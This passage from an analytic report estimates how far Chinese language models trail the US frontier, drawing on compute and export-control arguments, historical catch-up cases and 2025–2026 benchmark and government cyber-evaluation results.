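some 80,000 times the compute behind the original Transformer experiments. For recent methods the difference is much smaller. Five of the innovations on Barnett's list are DeepSeek's own, and their experiments add up to about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, roughly a sixth of the final run.

Export controls could therefore delay Chinese models while leaving Chinese research on methods almost unaffected, because the compute shortage is most severe for the final training run. Barnett's inference covers only the research. Recent methods already take a noticeable fraction of a full run's compute to develop, so a serious shortage would eventually affect the research too, unless researchers responded by looking for methods that need little compute to test. Barnett considers that response plausible.

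### Whether frontier models still need large pretraining runs

Grogan makes the stronger claim that frontier capability "no longer requires massive pre-training spend". His main evidence is that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. If he were right, hardware sanctions would target a stage of training that no longer mattered.

According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months all its gains came from post-training. So OpenAI stayed at the frontier during that time without a larger base model.

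It still needed a lot of chips to do so. Grogan himself cites an estimate of about $500 million for training GPT-4.5, and even a smaller run can be far beyond the means of most developers. The post-training consisted largely of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training rewards the successful attempts. SemiAnalysis describes the leading companies as intent on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning. The modest pretraining figure may also leave out a larger run elsewhere. Ho thinks there is some chance that OpenAI partly distilled o3 from GPT-4.5.

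The leading labs have not given up on larger base models. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining and can scale it up again, and the AI news site Transformer argued in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that the race to do so was not over. Grogan calls a return to larger runs "analytically secondary", since GPT-5 has already shown another way to make progress. But it would matter a great deal to a country trying to catch up, because the leading labs would then have larger base models as well as everything they had learned about post-training.

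The part of the claim that holds up is still useful to a country under sanctions, which can use its scarce chips to post-train an open-weight base model. How good the resulting model is depends on the quality of the base model others are willing to release.

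## How long earlier late entrants took

The measured efficiency gains give only a wide range for how long a developer short of compute would need to match a new model. Past cases of developers catching up help narrow that range. They also give a baseline for judging the effect of sanctions, since most of those developers could buy any chips they could afford. If developers without sanctions typically need a year to match a new model, a sanctioned country that also needs a year hasn't obviously been slowed by sanctions.

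### The models that followed GPT-3

OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. In Rethink Priorities' 2022 study *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier traced how the ability to build such a model spread. He called a model "GPT-3-like" if it predicted text token by token, used all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ operations to train. (GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³.) By September 2022 he had found 13 such models, including GPT-3.

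Most of the dates below are his estimates of when training ended, often months before the developer announced the model. The dates for YaLM 100B and GLM-130B are release or announcement dates. PanGu-alpha fell short of his threshold, and his survey did not include YaLM 100B.

| Model | Developer | Date | Months after GPT-3 | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-alpha | Huawei and partners, China | October 2020 | 5 | Worse |
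| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | December 2020 | 7 | Better |
| HyperCLOVA | Naver, South Korea | May 2021 | 12 | Possibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | June 2021 | 13 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | July 2021 | 14 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu, China | September 2021 | 16 | Probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google Research, US | November 2021 | 18 | Better |
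| OPT-175B | Meta, US | January 2022 | 20 | Similar |
| YaLM 100B | Yandex, Russia | June 2022 | 25 | Not assessed |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI, China | August 2022 | 27 | Probably better |

DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of GPT-3's release, but it had started scaling up language models before GPT-3 came out. It didn't publish Gopher until December 2021, so to an outsider the lag would have looked like 19 months. Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate replication, appeared 23 months after GPT-3. Google probably had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did. Cottier thinks it took 18 months mainly because its researchers were less interested in scaling language models. So some of these delays reflect a lack of interest more than a lack of ability.

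Inspur and Baidu needed 14 and 16 months when Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index. The two figures come from different measures, and GPT-3 surprised most of the field, so the comparison is not evidence that sanctions speed up development. But it suggests that a seven-month lag could easily occur without sanctions.

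The table also shows that announcements can be a poor guide to a model's capability. When Huawei's team described PanGu-alpha in April 2021, the technology news site VentureBeat wrote that it might be the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3. It had up to 200 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. But Cottier estimates that it received about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, and he is 90% confident that it was clearly less capable. He suggests that the team may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem it couldn't fix. VentureBeat also reported that Jack Clark, a former policy director of OpenAI, called Naver's HyperCLOVA "notable" for its scale. Naver published so little about the largest version that estimates of its compute differ tenfold, and Cottier gave even odds that it matched GPT-3.

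### Costs and obstacles

Cottier estimates that the compute for GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million, with a 90% interval of $5 million to $33 million. This is well above the $4.6 million that Pilz and colleagues cite. The final run of Meta's replication cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of Cottier's estimate for GPT-3. Including failed runs and preliminary experiments, GPT-3 cost about $49 million and the replication about $6 million. GPT-3's core team had 25 people, and Meta's had 11.

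Most of the saving came from better chips. OpenAI had used Nvidia's V100, while Meta used the newer A100, which cost about the same to rent and could be up to six times as efficient for this work. Even with access to the same research as Meta, a sanctioned country that had only V100s in 2022 could still have paid several times as much. Better methods helped too, though mostly after Meta had finished. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule, published in March 2022, cut the compute needed for a GPT-3 equivalent to about a third, and anyone could apply it.

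Compute was the biggest obstacle overall. On average it cost 16 times as much as the team's salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. The second obstacle was engineering skill. Cottier estimates that a core team needed at least two years of combined experience with billion-parameter models, including debugging them and running them efficiently.

Expertise and spending on compute can partly substitute for each other. Cottier thinks only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 by May 2022 with a total compute budget of $2 million, but that four people with the minimum experience could have done it with $10 million, because they could afford slower training and more failures.

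Yandex's model gives a more concrete idea of how much engineering matters. Yandex's *YaLM 100B* describes a model with 100 billion parameters and a training run of 65 days on 800 A100s. According to Khrushchev, Vasilev and colleagues (2022), in *YaLM 100B*, the model processed 300 billion tokens in that time. By the 6 × N × D rule, training took

6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹¹) = 1.8 × 10²³ operations,

which is enough to meet Cottier's threshold. But 800 A100s at their peak of 312 trillion operations a second could have done about 1.4 × 10²⁴ in 65 days, so Yandex got roughly 13% of what its chips could theoretically deliver. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, reported about 38% for its GPT-NeoX-20B. At that rate Yandex would have finished in about 22 days. (The 65 days may include restarts, in which case the training itself ran faster than 13%.) In the lag formula, getting three times as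 much out of the same chips is worth about five months.

Some groups relied on sponsors for compute. The cloud company CoreWeave provided chips to EleutherAI for free. French state agencies paid about $3.4 million for the compute behind BLOOM, an open model from an international collaboration, and the government-backed Peng Cheng Lab supplied computing for Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan. AI21 Labs had no such help and had raised only $34.5 million when it announced its model, so a run costing a few million dollars was a large commitment. Although sponsorship was available, Cottier was 85% confident that no university, very small company or state lab had built a GPT-3-like model on its own by mid-2022.

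The most useful thing later developers learned from GPT-3 was that the approach worked, and the published details helped less. Cottier guesses that without the papers on GPT-3 and scaling laws, another developer would have taken six months to discover either, with a 90% interval from 1 to 18 months. Disclosing all the training settings saved a replicator about 8% of its compute. A lack of open training code delayed EleutherAI by about two months but Meta by only two weeks, so open methods help weak teams more than strong ones. Cottier says that much of this is judgement, and many of his estimates could be off by a factor of several. Still, none of these savings is large enough to make up for being a generation behind in chips.

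### xAI and catch-up with abundant chips

GPT-4, released in March 2023, was harder to match. On the Epoch Capabilities Index it scores 125.8. Mistral and Meta passed that score in July 2024, 16 months later, and xAI did so with Grok 2, which it released in August. The following compute estimates and scores are from Epoch AI:

| Model | First published | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
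| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 128.3 |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.8 |
| Grok 2 (xAI) | August 2024 | 3.0 × 10²⁵ | 130.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (Alibaba) | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | unknown | 134.9 |
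| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |

Differences of a few points mean little, because the confidence intervals are often ten points wide and Epoch tested some models in versions released months after the first. The compute column shows that Mistral, Meta and xAI each used at least as much compute as OpenAI had used for GPT-4, while Alibaba used about a third as much as OpenAI.

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023, according to Contrary Research's company profiles. In September 2024, xAI opened Colossus, a data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100s. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025) quotes xAI's researchers as saying that Grok 3 used 10 to 15 times as much training compute as Grok 2. By Epoch AI's estimates, the increase was about 12-fold in six months. Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data trained with more than 10²⁶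 operations.

At peak speed, Colossus could have done that much arithmetic in 41 days. Ten thousand chips that only just met the processing threshold of the 2022 export rule would have taken 3.7 years.

xAI is therefore an extreme version of the follower that raises its compute faster than the leaders do. It caught up within two years of its founding. Grok 3 scored below OpenAI's o1, which had come out in December 2024. Grok 4 scored slightly above o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, although the intervals overlap. xAI did not stay level for long: GPT-5 scored 150.0 a month later and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154.0 in November.

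xAI spent heavily to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. The same training would have taken 10,000 H100s 2.8 years. By January 2026 xAI had raised $42.7 billion, according to Alexander Zou of Contrary Research.

*Grok 3 Scales Up* treats the model as a sign that spending more compute on training still works. That seems right, but xAI gained little from the extra compute. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much as DeepSeek-V3 and scored only two points higher. Given the growth rates in the lag formula, a developer with a hundredth of the compute should have been about 20 months behind, but DeepSeek published V3 two months before xAI released Grok 3. The formula assumes that both sides use equally good methods, apart from a delay, which clearly wasn't true here.

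xAI may also have been lucky with its timing. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Grok 3* argues that a late start looked close to insurmountable while progress came from ever larger pretraining runs. Between Grok 2 and Grok 3 the main source of progress changed, which helped xAI and DeepSeek alike, since the leaders' long experience of pretraining counted for less. If so, a late entrant's prospects depend partly on whether it arrives just before or just after such a change, and a sanctioned developer can benefit from one as much as a free buyer can.

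### Mistral, the United Arab Emirates and South Korea

Most unsanctioned entrants have done much worse than xAI. Former researchers from DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023, three months before xAI was founded. By July 2024 its best model, Mistral Large 2, was about as good as Meta's and had used as much compute as GPT-4. Mistral then fell behind. Its Medium 3, released in May 2025, was roughly level with OpenAI's eight-month-old o1-preview and scored below the model that DeepSeek had released in December 2024 using about a sixth of the compute behind Mistral Large 2.

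Mistral was free to buy H100s, so something else held it back, possibly a lack of money. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, a large sum for a European start-up but a small fraction of xAI's total. Epoch has no compute estimate for Medium 3, so it's impossible to tell how much of the shortfall came from small training runs and how much from weaker methods.

The United Arab Emirates had more money than most late entrants. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released its first large open model, Falcon 40B, in May 2023 and Falcon 180B that September. It trained Falcon 180B on 3.5 trillion tokens using up to 4,096 A100s, for a total of about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations. Falcon 180B was among the best open-weight models of its day and scored between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, depending on the test. Fifteen months later, DeepSeek trained V3 with slightly less compute, and it comfortably outperformed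 GPT-4.

The institute never came close to the frontier again. In September 2025 another Abu Dhabi group released K2 Think, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model built on an open-weight base from Alibaba. The UAE is an imperfect example of a country that could buy chips freely, because the American rules of October 2023 also required licences for advanced chips going there, but Falcon 180B came out before those rules.

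South Korea had a large language model within a year of GPT-3 but didn't stay near the frontier. In August 2025 the government chose five teams, led by Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, to build national models with state-funded computing. Their target was 95% of the performance of the world's leading models. LG's entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters and uses 23 billion of them per token. Training it on about 11 trillion tokens took around 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half as many as DeepSeek-V3 took.

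K-EXAONE came first in the programme's initial evaluation in January 2026, and the government dropped Naver and NC AI. Naver had broken the requirement to build a model independently by using a component from the Qwen models of Alibaba, a Chinese competitor. It did so even though it had trained one of the first GPT-3-sized models less than five years earlier and South Korea faced no chip sanctions.

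### Reproducing reasoning training after DeepSeek-R1

The fastest catch-up on record was on a training method, mostly by small groups. DeepSeek released its reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025. It published the weights and described the reinforcement learning used to train them, but did not release the training data or code. Within days, the developer platform Hugging Face started a project called Open-R1 to reconstruct the missing parts.

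Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced the basic effect within a week. Their TinyZero project trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a number puzzle for less than $30 of compute, and it learned to check its attempts and try again. In February another Berkeley group released DeepScaleR, a model with 1.5 billion parameters that scored 43% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, slightly better than o1-preview. The compute cost about $4,500, but the group had started from a small model that DeepSeek had already distilled from R1.

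The most complete reproduction came from ByteDance and Tsinghua University in March. Their method, DAPO, brought a Qwen base model with 32 billion parameters to 50% on the same competition. DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning had brought that base model to 47% in twice as many training steps. ByteDance and Tsinghua also published their code and data. An outside team had therefore improved on DeepSeek's method in about two months, using a model roughly a twentieth of R1's size.

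None of these projects reproduced R1 itself, which scored about 80% on the 2024 AIME. They also skipped the step that took the most computation, training the base model, because anyone could download one from Alibaba or DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations in total and that its base model, V3, accounted for 3.4 × 10²⁴ of them, or 85%. Reinforcement learning is also easy to apply to a competition with short numerical answers, because a program can check every attempt. Success in such a competition is little evidence of success on coding projects or other long tasks.

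This is still the most encouraging case so far for a country with few chips. Once someone has published a working recipe and a good base model is available, the delay in learning a post-training method can be as short as two months. This makes d small in the lag formula but does not change R.

### Separating chip access from money and skill

Mistral and the Emirati and Korean developers have all trailed the frontier by more than the best Chinese developers have, despite having better access to chips. Chinese developers would therefore probably have lagged somewhat even without sanctions, as they did with GPT-3.

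DeepSeek and Mistral differ in staff, methods and money as well as in chip access, so DeepSeek's success against Mistral doesn't show that sanctions have no effect. To measure the effect, one would have to know what DeepSeek or Alibaba would have built with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, and no unsanctioned developer is similar enough to either to show that.

A developer's compute is roughly the smaller of what it can afford and what it can obtain. Mistral was probably limited by money, so a ban on the newest chips would have set it back, but perhaps not by much. xAI had so much money that only the supply of chips and electricity limited it. A Chinese company with the same money could not legally have bought Colossus, so it could not have increased its compute twelvefold within six months as xAI did. Sanctions should therefore hurt rich and ambitious entrants most, which makes China's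 largest technology companies more exposed than a poorer country's start-ups. For the poorer country, sanctions add to a shortage of money and engineers that would have kept it from the frontier anyway.

All of these cases suffer from selection bias, because developers rarely publish their failures. Cottier knew of only two deliberate attempts to replicate GPT-3. Meta's succeeded and EleutherAI's fell short, and outsiders know about the second mainly because EleutherAI works in public. A company that abandons a multimillion-dollar training run has little reason to announce it. Secret successes may bias the sample in the other direction, since a government could have matched GPT-3 without announcing it, as Cottier acknowledges, but abandoned projects are probably much more common. The lags in this section come from developers that finished, so a new entrant, sanctioned or not, should expect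 a longer wait and a fair chance of failing.

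## Benchmark measurements of China's distance from the frontier

In the spring and summer of 2026, estimates of how far China's best language models trailed American ones ranged from about five weeks to more than eight months. Most of the disagreement comes from which tasks the evaluators chose, which Chinese model they tested and how they converted scores into time.

### From scores to months

To measure China's lag in time, analysts usually find the date when a frontier model first reached a Chinese model's benchmark score, then count forward to the Chinese model's release.

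Epoch AI gives Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 6 November 2025, a score of 145.05 on its Capabilities Index (ECI). The first American model at that level was OpenAI's o3, which came out on 16 April 2025 and scored 146.76. The lag is therefore

16 April to 6 November 2025 = 204 days, or about 6.7 months.

This is slightly too short, because o3 is 1.7 points better than the Chinese model. The previous American leader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro of March 2025, scored 144.03, a point below the Chinese model, and counting from its release gives a little over seven months. Frontier scores jump from one release to the next, so nobody can observe the day the frontier passed 145.05. The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, treats the two counts as a lower and an upper bound, and prefers to fit a smooth line through the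 frontier models and read the date off that. Epoch AI's fitted line rises by 14 points a year from September 2024, or one ECI point about every 26 days.

The scores are also uncertain. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Kimi K2 Thinking's score has risen to 146.11, with a 90% interval from 143.63 to 147.45. With the American scores held fixed, the bottom of that interval gives a lag of 7.2 months and the top gives 4.9. A one-month difference between two models' lags therefore means very little.

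All of these counts measure how long ago the leader reached the follower's current score. scaling01 distinguishes this from the forward-looking gap, the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The two are equal if the lag is constant, but the forward-looking gap is longer if the lag is growing. Nobody can measure the forward-looking gap until the follower reaches that level.

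### Averages for China and for open weights

Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The average covers every day on which it had scores for both countries. For each day, Epoch AI matches the best Chinese model to the most recent leading American model that scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 14 months earlier. Because the average includes the waits between Chinese releases, it is longer than the lag on the day a strong Chinese model comes out. It also gives the slow start of 2023 and 2024 as much weight as later periods, so it is not an estimate of the current lag.

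Epoch AI has made a similar calculation for open-weight models. It first found that the best of them trailed the frontier by three months and about 7 points, using data from January 2023 to October 2025. For 1 January to 28 May 2026, it found a gap of four months and 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points.

The estimated lag is four months for open-weight models and seven for Chinese models, even though nearly all leading Chinese models have open weights. Much of the difference comes from the rule for deciding when a model has caught up. For the 2026 figure of four months, Epoch AI resampled its benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the resamples. Under a stricter rule, which requires a higher central score, the lag is six months. Because the older seven-month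 figure and the new four-month figure use different rules, they don't show that China has nearly halved its lag.

American open-weight models are also relevant, at least for the earlier years. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B scored 129.0 in July 2024, when the best Chinese model scored 125.3. The open-weight lag is the relevant one for a country that can only download models, because it measures how far the best available model is behind the frontier, regardless of who built it.

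### Public and held-out tasks

Epoch AI warns that its open-weight figure may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, but this is much harder with a *held-out* test, whose questions the evaluator keeps private.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, uses both kinds. CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro about level with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were two months old, but CAISI found it closer in capability to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

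As in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the result depends on the difference between a model's capability θ and a task's difficulty δ. CAISI sets the probability of success at

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI's capability score gives equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each 200-point difference corresponds to a threefold difference in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

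The gap varies greatly between tests. These are some of CAISI's results, in per cent of tasks solved:

| Benchmark | Access | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | Public | 97 | 92 | 100 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Public | 90 | 91 | 96 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Public | 74 | 79 | 81 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Held out | 46 | 63 | 79 |
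| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | Held out | 44 | 60 | 78 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | CAISI's selection from an existing platform | 32 | 46 | 71 |

DeepSeek's model probably trails by more on the held-out tests partly because DeepSeek had tuned it to the public ones, but the held-out tests are also harder. All three models are near the maximum score on the mathematics test, so it could not have shown a large gap even if one existed. DeepSeek's model does badly on the hacking challenges even though they come from an existing platform, but CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks.

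Kimi K2 Thinking had shown a similar pattern on tests with no secret questions. CAISI (2025) found that it scored within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, and got 93.1% on a mathematics competition against GPT-5's 91.8%. On Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%. In September 2025 CAISI had also found that DeepSeek's largest deficits were in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek V3.1. Chinese models are further behind the frontier on long tasks with many steps than on questions with short answers.

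The eight-month figure also depends on which Chinese model is measured. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 149.24 on the ECI. The first American model at that level was GPT-5, released 8.5 months earlier, so Epoch AI's data give nearly the same lag as CAISI's tests. But four days before V4 Pro, Moonshot had released a higher-scoring model, Kimi K2.6. It scores 151.00, just above GPT-5, and the first American model to match it was Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a lag of 5.0 months. The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than two points, well inside the margin of error, yet their lags differ by three and a half months. The smooth trend line is less sensitive to small score differences and gives 9.2 months for V4 Pro and 7.6 for Kimi K2.6. Eight months therefore seems right for DeepSeek and perhaps a little long for China's best developer at the time, although CAISI's own trend lines also put the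 gap between the two countries at roughly eight months.

CAISI has a stake in the results. It belongs to the department that administers the chip controls, and the announcement of its September 2025 evaluation quoted the Commerce Secretary saying that "American AI dominates". However, it committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing V4 Pro's results, and it checked that it was running the model properly by reproducing DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond. The agreement with the ECI is also reassuring.

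CAISI's findings on price became more favourable to DeepSeek. In September 2025 an American model matched the best DeepSeek model for 35% less on average. By May 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini, the nearest American equivalent, on five of seven benchmarks. V4 Pro can therefore be competitive for buyers who don't need the best model, even though it is eight months behind the frontier.

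### Kimi K3 and the July 2026 rankings

Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" the American lead. The main evidence was that Kimi K3 had passed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Arena in front-end coding (building the visible part of web pages).

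Arena is a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Its ratings reflect taste as well as correctness, and most users don't set tasks that would take an expert a day, so a model can win votes with attractive web pages and still fail at long programming jobs. Stanford University calculated that the best American model led the best Chinese model on Arena by 2.7% in March 2026. The zero point of Arena ratings is arbitrary, however, so a percentage difference has no natural meaning. If the ratings were near 1,500, a gap of 2.7% would be about 40 points, and users would prefer the American model in about 56% of votes. In the same month, the best Chinese model on the ECI matched the level GPT-5 had reached seven months earlier. Both measurements can be right, because a frontier model from seven months earlier answers most everyday questions well.

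Kimi K3 also came third on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. From this result, scaling01 estimates a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, because Kimi K3 scored between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. Lines fitted through each country's leading models give a lag of 2.9 months.

Using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scaling01 estimated China's lag behind the frontier at 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months with fitted lines. The estimate used a preliminary score of 155.5. Epoch AI's later score of 157.33 is also between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, so the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months still holds.

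The two indexes disagree because they contain different tasks. Agent tasks and short coding problems, which developers can train for directly, make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and scaling01 considers the index a measure of everyday usefulness more than of general capability. The ECI also covers difficult mathematics, where Kimi K3 was weak. Kimi K3 did worse on Epoch AI's FrontierMath problems than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older. The ECI is the better measure of general capability because it covers such problems and does not depend on hand-chosen weights, though a company choosing a coding assistant might reasonably care more about the Artificial Analysis index.

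Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks was narrower still. Of these, 24 tested vision or agent tasks, and none tested cyber security, biology or long documents. Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

### Cyber tasks

Cyber security is one of the few fields in which government evaluators have measured the lag separately. According to *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. On 70 tests of narrow cyber skills, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, released 4.3 months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro fell between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. The lag was slightly longer on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to break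 into over many steps.

GLM-5.2 did better in cyber security than on general tests, where its ECI score of 152.0 puts it 6.9 months behind Gemini 3 Pro, the first American model at that level. CAISI (2026) judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, though still behind the American frontier. So cyber security isn't always the field in which Chinese models are furthest behind, despite CAISI's earlier results, and the measured gap depends on whether a test covers single skills or a whole attack.

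A week after Kimi K3 appeared, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) compared it with the strongest American models, whose safeguards the evaluators had switched off:

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, score | 24% | 32% | Higher |
| ExploitBench, tasks ending in full control of the target program | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
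| Simulated company network, average step reached out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models completed it in six and seven. The joint assessment does not estimate the lag in months, and its overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on a single benchmark. Still, Kimi K3 was clearly behind on long attacks, even though it had passed Fable 5 in web-page votes. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, CAISI's cyber trend lines for both countries have risen since early 2025, with Chinese models consistently lower.

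The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* is slightly more favorable. It reports that at the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero on Irregular's CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Closed models first solved some of the scenarios in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has since done so too. That would put Kimi K3 roughly half a year behind in solving any scenario at all. Irregular thinks the gap may be shrinking on some long tasks, but it still finds the best closed models much more reliable.

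### Release dates and completion dates

Nearly all of these measurements use a model's release date, which can be long after training ends, as it was for DeepMind's Gopher. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, but its employees had access to a version of the model, possibly not the final one, from 24 February. Epoch AI's list of frontier models doesn't include Mythos Preview, but scaling01 estimates the model's ECI at 161. The listed models first reached that level on 23 April, with GPT-5.5 Pro. The frontier may therefore have reached 161 about two months earlier if models are dated by internal use rather than release.

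This doesn't change Kimi K3's lag, because Kimi K3 scores well below 161, but it will lengthen the measured time to match Mythos Preview once a Chinese model does. Chinese developers also finish their models some time before releasing them, so only the difference between the two delays biases the lag. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add a month to the true lag. This is a guess, but the direction is plausible. Epoch AI also warns that leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models.

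### Changes in the lag since January 2025

The table below applies the same conversion to successive Chinese models. The months are calculated from the scores and release dates in Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026. The last column uses Epoch AI's trend line instead of individual American models.

| Chinese model | Released | ECI | Points behind the best US model | Months since a US model first reached its score | Months behind the trend line |
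|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 6.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.0 | 7.6 | 5.0 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | 8.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 5.2 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

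DeepSeek-R1's lag is the most sensitive to the method of any row in the table. R1 came out a month after o1, which scored three points higher. The lag would be 4.3 months if counted from the release of o1-mini, the last leading American model that R1 outscored.

Measured by the trend line, China's lag grew from about two months in early 2025 to more than seven in early 2026, then fell to about five with Kimi K3. The gap in points rose and fell similarly. The gap in AISI's cyber figures also narrowed in 2026. Measured against individual American models, the lag has stayed between 4.4 and 6.7 months since November 2025, falling slightly over that period.

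These rows show the lag just after the release of a strong Chinese model, when it is shortest. The lag then grows by a day every day until the next strong Chinese model appears. On 1 September 2026, Kimi K3 still had the highest Chinese score, a level the frontier had passed 5.9 months earlier.

The same data can answer the question the other way round, by showing how long each American record stood before a Chinese model equalled it:

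| American model | Released | First Chinese model to reach its score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 7.2 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | None by 1 September 2026 | More than 5.9 |

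These times are longer because a Chinese model must match the full American jump before it counts. They also suggest that the gap has narrowed somewhat since o3, but the later rows make China look faster than it is. A recent American model has a finished time only if a Chinese model caught up quickly, and the slower cases are still unfinished. Kimi K3 also accounts for the last two completed rows, so much of the apparent improvement depends on one model.

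Several Chinese developers were close behind it. By mid-August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had scored 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro 155.2, so they were 4.9 and 6.2 months behind the frontier at release. The June model from MiniMax, another well-known Chinese developer, was 9.8 months behind. A national lag is measured from the country's best company, and the average company is further behind.

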